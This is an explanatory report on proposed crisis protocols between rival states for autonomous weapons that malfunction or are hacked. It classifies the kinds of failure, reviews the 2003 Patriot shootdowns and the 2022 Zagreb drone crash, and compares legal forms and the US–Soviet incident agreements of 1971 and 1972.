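# Crisis protocols for autonomous weapons that malfunction or are hacked

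## What a crisis protocol for failed or hacked weapons is

A crisis protocol for autonomous weapons is a set of rules that two or more states agree on in advance for when such a weapon attacks, or appears about to attack, without an order from its own side. The cause may be a malfunction or a hack. The rules cover what the weapon does by default, what its owner tells the other side, and how the other side may respond while the facts are unclear. Rival navies have followed similar rules since the 1970s, but protocols for autonomous weapons are still at the proposal stage.

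An invented case shows what the rules would have to deal with. Two states dispute a stretch of mountain border, and both have moved troops towards it. One of them patrols its side with armed drones that can find and attack targets on their own. One night the operators lose contact with a drone. Without orders, it crosses the disputed line at 180 kilometres an hour and heads for an artillery position 30 kilometres beyond. The operators cannot tell whether a part has failed, whether someone is feeding the drone false position signals, or whether someone else has taken control of it. On the other side, where everyone expects an attack that week, an air-defence officer sees an armed aircraft on a sensible attack route and has ten minutes to respond before it reaches the artillery.

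What happens next depends on what the drone does, what its owner says, and what the other side does. Engineers and commanders decided long before that night how the drone would behave if it lost contact. It might circle, fly home, come down, or carry on with its mission. The owner can call the other side at once, which means admitting that it has lost control of an armed aircraft, or it can keep quiet and hope the drone turns back. The other side can wait, shoot down the drone, or attack the base it came from.

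The usefulness of each of these choices depends on the others. If the drone's fallback is to fly home, the owner can say that it should turn within two minutes, and the air-defence officer can watch the radar to see whether it does. If the fallback is to continue, a warning may show that the owner meant no harm, but the other side still has to shoot the drone down. An owner that expects to lose its base whether or not it gives a warning has little reason to give one.

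Drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz when Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *AI and International Stability* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expected such encounters to become harder to manage as militaries gave drones more autonomy.

### The basic terms

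An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human command once someone has activated it. UN guidance uses nearly the same definition, describing systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither definition requires the weapon to be sophisticated. A munition that circles until it detects a radar signal on a stored list would qualify, while a far more advanced drone that a pilot steers and fires by radio would not.

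Specialists often describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it is running. A broken radio link can move a weapon from the second category to the third without anyone intending it, because the supervisor can no longer tell the weapon to stop.

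An uncommanded act is something a weapon does that no one in its owner's chain of command ordered or wanted. It is a malfunction if a fault in hardware, software or sensors caused it and nobody interfered. It is a compromise if an outsider or insider interfered and changed what the weapon did, whether by jamming, false signals or a full takeover. Some uncommanded acts are neither. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a weapon may follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted a person in the same position to do.

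The owner state is the state that deployed the weapon, regardless of who built it or who may be controlling it now. The affected state is the state that the weapon has harmed or is approaching. This will usually be the owner's rival, but a stray weapon can also reach a neutral neighbour or an ally.

A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or a rule of conduct, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. In the CNAS paper, the term covers anything states do, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. Most of a crisis protocol consists of such measures. The weapon's default behaviour is the unusual part, because the owner has to build it into the machine beforehand and cannot leave it to diplomats during a crisis.

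Horowitz and Scharre base these measures on the interest all countries share in avoiding accidental war, and they call them no panacea. A protocol based on that interest does little to restrain a government that wants the war. Such a government might even find one useful, since it could attack on purpose and then report a fault. Any rule calling for the affected state to hold back therefore has to work even when that state suspects the report is false.

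### Why a machine's mistake differs from an officer's

Armed forces have always made mistakes in tense places, and governments have usually managed to cope with the consequences. Autonomous weapons change this problem in a few ways.

Nobody on the spot can reinterpret an autonomous weapon's orders. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain with that instruction can show resolve and then back off, or ignore a standing order that has plainly stopped making sense. An autonomous system follows its programming whether or not the rules still fit, and no commander can foresee every situation a patrol will meet. Leaders who send such weapons into a crisis therefore commit themselves in advance to certain actions, including some they would call off if they could.

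The 2021 paper went further and claimed that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance. That claim is out of date, because current language models easily handle a sentence like the captain's order. The drone over the mountains may not run such a model, though. If it did, its owner would instead have to worry about how the model would apply the order in an untested situation.

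Human control is also imperfect, and Horowitz and Scharre note that national leaders do not fully command their own forces. But if one captain misjudges an encounter, the captain of the next ship may still judge correctly. Drones of one type share software and parts, so they may all have the same flaw or be open to the same hack. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault affects many units at once. Suppose the drone in the invented case crossed the line because a recent update mishandles the loss of satellite positioning. If someone then jams satellite signals along the whole border, thirty drones may cross within the hour. That would look much more like a planned attack than a single crossing, and the owner could not end the matter by apologising for one aircraft.

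Speed is another problem. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to direct. Horowitz and Scharre worry that in such combat a minor misstep or accident could grow into a catastrophe before anyone had time to intervene. They present this picture of whole wars as a hypothesis. Even in slower combat, governments may not have time to respond. An air-defence crew can fire within ten minutes, which is probably too short for two governments to find the right people, agree on what happened and decide what to do. If the affected state's air defences also fire automatically, the first exchange may be over before either government hears of it.

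Failures may also be most likely when they would do the most harm. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a military which believes its rival is rushing a new system into service will be tempted to cut its own testing short, and that historically this pressure has peaked just before and during wars. They suggest that it may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. But they also point out that armed forces have an interest in weapons that work, and already have institutions to test them. Outsiders can't easily judge how these pressures balance out for autonomous weapons, because states seldom publish their test results. Still, it seems unwise to plan as if weapons fielded in a hurry will fail only when tensions are low.

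### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act that caused it, and inadvertent when someone intended the act but not its effect on the rival. If a drone strays across a border, the crossing is accidental. Suppose the affected state then shoots it down and, as a precaution, switches on every air-defence radar along the border, which its commanders mean as routine defence. The drone's owner, which may not yet know that it has strayed, sees the radars come on and concludes that an attack is coming. This second step is inadvertent because the affected state acted deliberately but did not intend to cause alarm.

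The owner can make the same kind of mistake while trying to help. If it sends fighters to shoot down its own drone before the drone reaches the artillery, the other side will see several more armed aircraft heading for the line.

A single incident can contain both kinds, and they call for different remedies. Better engineering and a sensible default for when a weapon loses contact make the accidental step rarer or less harmful. They don't stop a rival from misreading what people do next. Warnings and agreed limits address that risk. A state could build excellent drones and still need these warnings and limits, because its neighbour's drones may be worse.

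Not all writers distinguish between the two words. Horowitz and Scharre use "inadvertent" for any conflict that neither side wanted, including one that begins with a machine's error. The narrower sense is more useful for drafting a protocol because it separates problems that engineers can fix from those that only the two governments can fix.

### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no agreement written to deal with malfunctioning or hacked autonomous weapons is in force, so far as public records show. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, observed that there were "no established protocols for when things go wrong" and proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to fill the gap. Governments have discussed the issue a good deal since then, most of all in the autumn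 of 2026.

The UN talks come closest by subject. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states will then decide whether to make it binding, Jurist reported. Even a strong text might not tell two rivals what to do in the ten minutes after a weapon malfunctions or is hacked, because the talks are mainly about whether the existing laws of war are enough to govern machines that choose targets.

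Washington and Beijing have approached the problem differently. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns the decision to launch a major operation, and nobody launched one in the mountain case. It also doesn't address what should happen once a weapon has lost contact with the person involved.

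Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries come closer to a crisis protocol. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to set up a separate channel for AI-related incidents. Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which draws on a US Department of War release. They announced no protocol. In mid-November, work on the memorandum was still going slowly because of disagreements inside the US administration, according to a South China Morning Post account relayed by Церковный (2026) in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. A signed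 memorandum would give the two militaries a better basis for talking in a crisis, but they would still have to agree what a drone does when it loses contact and how long the other side should hold its fire.

### The parts of a protocol

A full protocol has eight parts, listed below in an order that suits drafting because the later parts depend on the earlier ones. For example, a duty to warn has little effect until the parties have agreed what they must warn about.

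1. Coverage: which weapons and which failures count. The parties to the border dispute would have to decide whether a hacked drone falls under the same rules as a faulty one, and what to do about a drone that worked exactly as programmed.
2. Parties and form: who joins, and whether they sign a treaty, a memorandum between militaries or something looser.
3. Fallback behaviour: what the owner has set a weapon to do when it detects a fault or suffers a lost link, meaning the loss of its communication connection with its operators.
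4. Warning: who calls whom, how soon and with what information. This normally requires an incident channel, a standing line between governments or militaries for reporting and discussing an incident.
5. Proof: how the owner can show that the act was a failure and not an attack, preferably without giving away how the weapon works.
6. Limits on response: what each side may do until the facts are known. An escalation limit is an agreed ceiling of this kind. It might allow the affected state to shoot down the drone but not to strike its base during the first hour.
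7. Legal force: whether the protocol still binds the owner state, and who answers for the damage, when that state no longer controls its own weapon.
8. Rehearsal: practising all of this in peacetime, with the people who would be on duty at ten past two in the morning.

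## Deciding which failures the protocol covers

The operators in the mountain case know they have lost their drone, but they don't know why. If the protocol covers faults but not hacking, they can't tell whether it applies, and an investigation may take months to find out. Drafters therefore have to separate the cause of a failure from the event that triggers the protocol. The cause still matters because it affects how much the owner can know and whether its other weapons are likely to fail in the same way.

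### Seven kinds of failure

Seven classes of failure cover most of the ways an autonomous weapon could do something its government did not want. The detection times below are rough judgements, since armed forces publish few figures on how quickly they notice these failures.

| Class | Test | When the owner is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software fault | A part or program departed from its design, and nobody interfered with it. | Within seconds if the weapon monitors that part and can still report; otherwise perhaps only from the wreck |
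| Sensor or recognition error | The equipment worked as designed, but the weapon took one thing for another. | When a person checks the target against other information, often after the attack |
| Correct execution of a bad setting | The weapon recognised everything correctly and followed a setting that nobody would have wanted in that situation. | When somebody sees the result, because no instrument shows a fault |
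| Jamming or false navigation signals | An outsider interfered with the signals reaching the weapon, but not with its software or orders. | Within seconds for most jamming; minutes or longer for false signals, which can look normal |
| Takeover by an outsider | Someone outside the owner's forces gave the weapon orders or changed its software. | Loss of control may show at once; proof of the cause may take weeks |
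| Sabotage by an insider | Someone with legitimate access secretly altered the weapon so that it would misbehave. | Often weeks or months, because the change can look like routine maintenance |
| Unauthorised use | The weapon obeyed one of the owner's own people, who had no authority to give the order. | Minutes to hours, if the owner keeps records that this person could not alter |

Faults and recognition errors are malfunctions, while jamming, takeover and sabotage are compromises. Bad settings and unauthorised use are neither, so a protocol that mentioned only malfunctions and hacks would leave them out. Yet the air-defence officer across the border would see the same aircraft on the same route, whatever the cause.

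Unauthorised use is also hard to fit within the definition of an uncommanded act. If a lieutenant launches a drone without permission, someone in the chain of command has still ordered the attack. Drafters can fix this by defining an uncommanded act as one that nobody with the authority to order it did order. The other side will probably be especially suspicious of claims of unauthorised use, because a state could easily blame a lieutenant for an attack it ordered.

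The boundaries between classes aren't clear. Modern recognition software learns from example images, so when it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, there may be no faulty line of code to find. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this opacity among the problems AI brings to weapons, along with drift, a decline in performance after a system enters service. A drone that passed every test in spring could be misreading targets by autumn even though nobody had altered it.

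A weapon's owner will often know that something is wrong well before knowing the cause. A broken antenna, a jammer and a hijacker who has locked out the operators may all produce the same frozen screen. Some weapons don't report back at all. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found computers able to run AI software but none of the communication parts needed for operator control. The owner of such a drone would have to learn of a failure from others, possibly the state the drone had hit.

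Wreckage can provide evidence after an attack. After a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, experts could read its code and stored terrain images because its small onboard computer was unencrypted, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The code showed them what kinds of target the drone could recognise. Such a drone apparently flies towards a place an operator has chosen, such as a petrol station, and then picks out the propane tanks by itself. But a list of target types can't show whether the operator intended a particular attack, and without knowing that, investigators can't tell a bad setting from an ordinary order.

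### Sisson's four phases and the replies

One attempt at a classification that rivals could share comes from an unofficial US–China dialogue, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. Initiation: a system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not.
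2. Action: the weapon or other platform does something that other states can observe.
3. Effect: the action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. Response: the harmed state limits the damage at home, fights the forces that it believes attacked it, or retaliates.

If the harmed state responds with AI-enabled weapons, one of those may fail too and make the crisis worse. In the mountain case, the initiation is the unknown fault or interference, and the action is the flight across the line. The air-defence officer can see only the action and has to choose a response before there is any effect.

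Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure that can start a crisis: errors in an AI model that people can identify, errors they can't identify, and signals distorted by natural causes. The unidentifiable errors include the ordinary opacity of AI models and what Sisson calls "malicious AI". Sisson also lists four kinds of government use, divided by whether the use is intentional or not (accidental or unauthorised) and whether it disrupts how something functions or destroys it. Disruption includes corrupting, distorting, denying or flooding a system. Destruction can be physical or come through a cyberattack.

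Most of the seven classes fit this scheme. Faults and recognition errors are technical failures, a rival's jamming is an intentional disruption, and the lieutenant's launch is an unauthorised use. A bad setting matches Sisson's broad description of a government that unknowingly does something dangerous, though it isn't clearly one of the four kinds. A criminal gang's hijacking of a drone does not fit, because no government has used anything. Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson as a member of the Chinese delegation, suggests sorting risks by whether a government's decision, a non-state actor or a technical flaw set them off, which would cover the gang.

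Sisson intended the scheme to help governments decide which crises to work on first. The usual method is to multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, but Sisson notes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun agrees, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. The alternatives are to count the scenarios that people can foresee or to start with the technology closest to deployment, but both can miss some crises. Because nobody can show that a class of failure is rare, someone drafting a protocol has a reason not to drop it on those grounds.

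In his reply, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposes that the US and Chinese governments build a joint taxonomy of failures and incidents and agree on what counts as, for example, an "accidental/unauthorized disruption of function". The dialogue's American and Chinese experts have already compiled separate lists of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that they did this so each side could see precisely what the other meant. Comparing the lists can reveal a disagreement over a word, but the governments would still have to agree on one meaning before using it in a protocol.

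Kahl also raises a problem that better definitions won't solve. Much of the relevant software has both civilian and military uses, and outsiders can hardly tell which military drones have AI on board. Inspections close enough to find out might expose weaknesses or help spies, so states have reason to refuse them. If a protocol applied only to "AI-enabled" drones, the affected state would have to take the owner's word for whether a drone was covered.

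Sun's reply deals more with what each state could do at home. It separates comprehensible errors, such as flawed algorithms, bad data and disconnected sensors, from incomprehensible ones, which come from opaque models or uncontrolled self-learning. Militaries would log errors by type and impact, and track the incomprehensible ones through regular reports of cases where a system's decision differed sharply from what people expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Sun argues that, over time, these records would help distinguish a model's limits from the effects of outside events.

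Good logs would help an owner notice that six drones with the same update had all made the same mistake, which is probably how a common-mode failure would first show up. The logs would be less useful during the incident itself. Engineers can also come to understand an error that was incomprehensible at first, so a rule that depended on the distinction between comprehensible and incomprehensible errors might produce one result in the first hour and another a year later.

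### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq its job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, though batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March, shortly before midnight British time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

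The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the long chain of causes that the British inquiry found. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and they were so broad that a descending jet met them. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had held their fire a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

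On 2 April, two batteries and a command centre made a similar mistake over central Iraq. One battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery did the same and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The reports reinforced one another, according to the military summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

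The Tornado's loss belongs to at least three of the seven classes because it involved a hardware fault, a recognition error, and a setting that the computer applied correctly although it was far too broad. The hardware fault was in the victim's aircraft, so a definition limited to faults in the weapon would have excluded it. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame, so a form that allowed only one cause would have produced a false answer.

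Under a strict definition, neither shootdown involved an autonomous weapon, because people decided to fire. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found the people who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and fired in what they perceived as self-defense. But the people involved may have contributed little to the decision. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Breaking Defense, which quotes Hawley, reports that the targets of 11 Patriot launches included two allied aircraft.

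The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, described the Patriot system's operation as largely automatic and said the army had trained operators to trust the software. In the 30 days of the campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The roughly 60 batteries deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a fatal misreading, a few million would still produce a few shootdowns. A weapon can therefore be very reliable by any ordinary standard and still fail often enough to need a protocol.

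These investigators also had advantages that rivals would lack. British and American teams shared information openly, and the British had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses from both forces. Even so, the Ministry of Defence took almost 14 months to publish its summary, and the US military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the Navy jet. The Defense Science Board added that there was often too little data to identify exactly what had failed.

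The first explanation for a failure can also change. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy initially blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. An owner should therefore be able to report "cause unknown" and correct its account later without breaking the protocol.

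### The Zagreb crash of 2022

Shortly after 11 p.m. on 10 March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Soviet-era Tu-141 reconnaissance drone crashed in Zagreb, the Croatian capital. AFP's *Drone that crashed in Zagreb carried a bomb* (2022) reported that it weighed more than six tonnes and came down next to a residence for 4,500 students. The bomb on board exploded. Nobody was hurt, but the blast damaged 96 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Soviet-era drone that crashed in Croatia carried aerial bomb, experts say* (2022). The drone had flown from the direction of Ukraine across three NATO members, passing briefly over Romania, then spending 40 minutes over Hungary and seven over Croatia.

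The Croatian government at first said the drone had run out of fuel. In April, investigators blamed a failed parachute in its landing system. Either account explains the crash, but not why an armed aircraft was over Zagreb, some 550 kilometres from Ukraine. A week after the crash, Prime Minister Andrej Plenković named three possibilities: a mistake, sabotage or a deliberate act. Nobody has publicly established which it was. The investigators found fresh blue and yellow paint as well as a Russian red star, and hinted that Ukraine was the likelier sender (Bandic, *Investigators*, Associated Press, 2022). Both Ukraine and Russia denied launching it. A year later, Croatia's defence minister said a full answer would have to wait until the war ended (Hina, *Drone crash case to be fully resolved only after Ukraine war ends*, 2023).

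The landing was therefore a hardware fault, but the flight could fit several classes of failure. Someone may have entered the wrong destination, the navigation may have failed, or someone may have interfered with it. The Tu-141 follows a course set before launch and doesn't choose its own targets, so a protocol limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the incident.

A protocol that waited for the owner to report a failure would not help either, since no owner came forward. The same thing happened in May 2026, when fishermen found a sea drone full of explosives on the Greek island of Lefkada. RBC-Ukraine's *Mysterious sea drone near Greece may have drifted off course* (2026) reported that Greek authorities said the drone was Ukrainian and investigators suspected a technical fault, but that Kyiv denied it was Ukrainian. The affected state needs to be able to start the procedure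 itself, even when it can only guess whom to call.

The Zagreb crash also shows the danger of too many alerts. According to N1's *Radars did not identify the crashed drone as 'right kind of alarm'* (2022), Plenković said that Romanian and Hungarian radars had not recognised the drone as "the right kind of alarm". The signal was intermittent, and there had been false alarms around that time, some of which had led to fighters being launched. A NATO official told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the three countries' air defences could not connect the scattered radar blips into a single flight path.

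Croatia's response was calm. The War Zone's *Tu-141 “Strizh” Missile-Like Drone From The War In Ukraine* reports that President Zoran Milanović quickly said the available information showed the drone "was not directed against Croatia". But Croatia was not on the verge of war with either possible sender, so it would be a mistake to expect the same patience from the air-defence officer in the mountains.

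### Listing systems or listing events

Drafters could list the weapons to cover, or they could list the events that trigger the protocol regardless of the weapon. A list of weapons is easier to administer because each military knows which units need training and which crews need the phone number, and it leaves less room for legal dispute. But each military would have to disclose part of its arsenal. The list would also go out of date whenever a software update gave an ordinary drone the ability to pick targets, and, as Kahl's objection implies, the other side might never know about the change.

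A protocol that covered only "weapons that select and attack targets without human command" would have missed both 2003 shootdowns and the Zagreb drone. It might also have missed the Ukrainian drones that crashed in Finland. DW reported that Ukraine apologised for those crashes and blamed Russian electronic interference. All these weapons did something dangerous that their owners either did not want or would not admit to.

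Events work better as a trigger because both sides can observe them. A usable clause might cover any armed uncrewed vehicle or automated air-defence unit that fires, crosses an agreed line or heads towards the other side's forces. It would apply if the owner did not authorise the act or cannot say whether it did. The affected state could invoke the clause based on what its radar shows. The owner would then use the seven classes in the follow-up report, where it could select several or none and revise its selection later.

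Such a clause covers remotely piloted weapons. A drone that has lost the link to its pilot follows stored instructions, just as an autonomous one would, and the state it approaches can't tell the difference. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find or receive a target, should be covered for the same reason. Human supervision isn't a good reason to exempt a weapon either. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that teaming people with machines would not be enough by itself to prevent unintended harm.

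Software that only advises commanders is a harder case. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that it can misidentify civilian sites as military targets or recommend steps that lead to unintended escalation. But a person with full authority still gives the order. If the protocol covered every order based on bad advice, it would become a general agreement on military mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to exclude the advice itself but cover an attack once the owner discovers that an automated system had misidentified the target. The protocol would then cover the attack on the Navy jet, in which the attackers acted on a command centre's order.

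### How serious an incident must be

A broad list of events needs a reporting threshold, or the channel will fill up with minor incidents. Suppose each side in the mountain dispute flies 100 armed patrols a day and one flight in fifty briefly loses its link. If every lost link required a call, the two duty officers would exchange four calls a day, about 120 a month, nearly all about drones that had reconnected before anyone answered. Within weeks the officers would stop taking the calls seriously. A rival could also provoke small incidents to keep the line busy.

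Now suppose the rule requires a call only when the link has been down for two minutes and the drone is less than 20 kilometres from the line and flying towards it. If one lost link in forty meets those conditions, the officers exchange three calls a month. At 180 kilometres an hour, though, the drone covers six kilometres during the wait, a fifth of the distance from the line to the artillery. It would be sensible to drop the wait for a drone that has already crossed the line.

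A rule that considers what the weapon was carrying and where it was heading would be better than one based on damage alone. A damage threshold is met too late to prevent the harm, and whether it is met can depend on luck. The Zagreb explosion cost an estimated $86,000, which would look minor on most scales, but on a slightly different path the six-tonne aircraft could have carried its bomb into a building full of sleeping students.

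The owner could record incidents below the threshold in the kind of error log that Sun proposes and give the other side a summary every few months. Thirty brief link losses in one valley may not justify a phone call, but together they could show that someone is jamming the area or that a whole fleet has the same faulty radio.

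## Choosing the parties and the legal form

After choosing which events trigger the protocol, its drafters must decide who will sign it and how binding it will be. Agreements with more parties and greater legal force usually take longer to conclude and are worded more vaguely. The two armies on the mountain border could probably agree on a list of radio frequencies in a few weeks. Getting more than a hundred governments, most with no troops there, to accept the same list would take years.

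### Four legal forms

International lawyers call any agreement that binds states a treaty, whatever its title. Americans often use the word only for agreements that need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A US president can also make binding agreements without the Senate, called executive agreements, and the heads of two navies may negotiate and sign one. A non-binding understanding, or political commitment, records what governments intend to do, and ignoring it breaks no law. In a unilateral declaration, one state announces how its own forces will behave.

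| Form | Cost to conclude | Cost to break | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that legislatures approve | Years of talks, then approval in each country | A breach of international law; leaving can take a year or more | A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) |
| Executive or navy-to-navy agreement | Months or years of talks, but a signature can be enough | A breach of international law; leaving usually takes some months' notice | The US–Soviet agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1989 |
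| Non-binding understanding | Often less, because nobody has to accept a legal duty | Lost trust, public criticism and perhaps retaliation | The US–China rules of behaviour of 2014 |
| Unilateral declaration | One government's decision | Lost credibility; the state can usually withdraw it at once | The first step in Thomas Shugart's 2024 plan |

An agreement with a simple legal form can still take years to negotiate. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was a short text that came into force on the day the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Horowitz and Scharre date the negotiations to 1967, which means they took about five years.

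The rules for leaving matter more here than in most agreements, because a crisis is when a government is most likely to want to leave. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a party must give six months' notice. A state leaving the CCW must wait a year, and if it is fighting a war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. With terms like these, the drone's owner would still have to warn its neighbour of an incident even if relations had collapsed that week. If the protocol let either side suspend it at will, the owner could drop that duty immediately. But some governments will sign only if they can suspend the protocol, and it is better to have them join on those terms than not at all.

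A legally binding agreement does little by itself in the first ten minutes of a crisis, since no court can act that fast. It helps earlier by giving military lawyers and staff officers a reason to write the rules into standing orders. But it can also restrain some states more than others. Horowitz and Scharre argue that democracies are often more likely to comply with what they sign, partly because their bureaucracies check compliance. A democracy that held back because it trusted a rival's promise could then suffer if the rival cheated. They suggest that this may push states towards less formal codes, which do little to restrain anyone's weapons.

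Defining a breach is also unusually difficult in a protocol for failures. Most safety agreements contain promises about conduct, such as keeping a certain distance from the other side's ships. A faulty drone can break such a promise even though nobody in its government decided to. Thomas Shugart, a former US submarine officer, warns in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that a violation during a crisis could seem to justify escalation in return, and that the agreement might then do more harm than good. The drafters can reduce this danger by treating the stray flight as the event that triggers the owner's duties. The owner would breach the protocol only if it then failed to call, or lied. The law of state responsibility separately governs whether it must also pay for the damage.

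### Who should join

Two rivals can negotiate faster than twenty states, and the pair most likely to fight most needs rules. Shugart adds that other states may follow if two powerful ones go first. But a bilateral agreement between Russia and Ukraine, even if one had been possible, would not have helped Croatia when the Tu-141 crashed in Zagreb.

Many states can write common rules together, and rivals can then refer to those rules in their own agreements. Western Pacific navies did roughly this in 2014 with a code for unplanned encounters at sea, which the US and Chinese militaries cited as a source of guidance in their bilateral rules. Shugart recommends the same method for uncrewed vehicles. Like-minded states can also adopt rules first, hoping to influence others.

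The drafters also have to decide which of each state's forces the protocol covers. The Pacific code is for navies, but much of the dangerous contact in the South China Sea involves coast guards. If the army in the mountain dispute signs but the border police fly their own armed drones, the air-defence officer will see an aircraft that no rule covers. Contractors cause a similar difficulty. According to Shugart, outsiders can't readily verify who owns a drone or whether a commercial operator is flying it for a state. It would therefore be sensible for each government to accept the protocol's duties for any armed uncrewed vehicle that operates on its behalf.

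### The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

The closest legal model is the agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It has no end date, and most of its main duties suit autonomous weapons well.

- Article 1: each side keeps up its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improves them as it sees fit. Neither side can inspect the other's.
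- Article 2: if an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war, the parties notify each other immediately. The owner of the weapon also makes every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage.
- Article 3: each side notifies the other at once if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something interferes with that system or its communications, and the event could create a risk of war.
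- Article 4: each side announces planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.
- Article 5: in other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side acts so as to make misunderstanding less likely, and either may ask the other for information.

Article 2 of the 1971 agreement covers "unexplained" incidents, so the owner has to call even when it doesn't know the cause, as with the frozen screen. Article 5 lets the affected state begin the exchange, though this would have helped the Croatian government only if it had known which government to ask. Article 3 also covers interference by an outsider, which is close to a cyberattack.

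The duty to render the weapon harmless is harder to transfer. It requires only effort, because the owner may be unable to stop the weapon. The operators in the mountains can't order their drone to land, and sending fighters after it could alarm the other side. A modern version should probably require the owner to tell the affected state immediately when it can't stop the weapon, so that state knows it must deal with the weapon itself.

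The article's threshold is also very high. Neither government appears to have reported a possible accidental detonation under it, so its central duty remains largely untested. The lack of reports may mean that the safeguards worked or that no incident was serious enough, but it can't show whether a government would have reported a serious incident if one had occurred.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

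By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were regularly following each other at close range, and their aircraft were flying low over each other's ships. The agreement the two countries signed in May 1972 let them keep watching each other but set rules for how to do it.

Ships must obey the international collision regulations and keep well clear of one another. A ship following another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not hinder or endanger it. Neither side may simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with caution, and may not practise attacks on them, perform aerobatics above ships or drop objects dangerously close. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that will endanger shipping or aircraft. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents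 through their naval attachés, and the two sides meet every year to review the agreement.

The annual meeting is easy to copy. It lets officers complain privately about an incident before it becomes a public quarrel, and they could also use it to review the summaries of minor link losses that the previous part of the protocol calls for.

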